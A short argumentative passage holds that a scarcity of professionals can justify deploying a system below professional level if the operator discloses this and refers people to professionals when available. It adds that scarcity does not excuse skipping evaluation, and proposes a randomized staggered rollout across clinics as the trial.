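A shortage of professionals can justify using a system that falls short of professional level, provided that the operator says so openly and sends people to a professional when one is available. The shortage doesn't justify skipping the trial, because an operator that can't reach every clinic at once can choose at random which clinics get the system first, then compare their patients with patients at the clinics still waiting.
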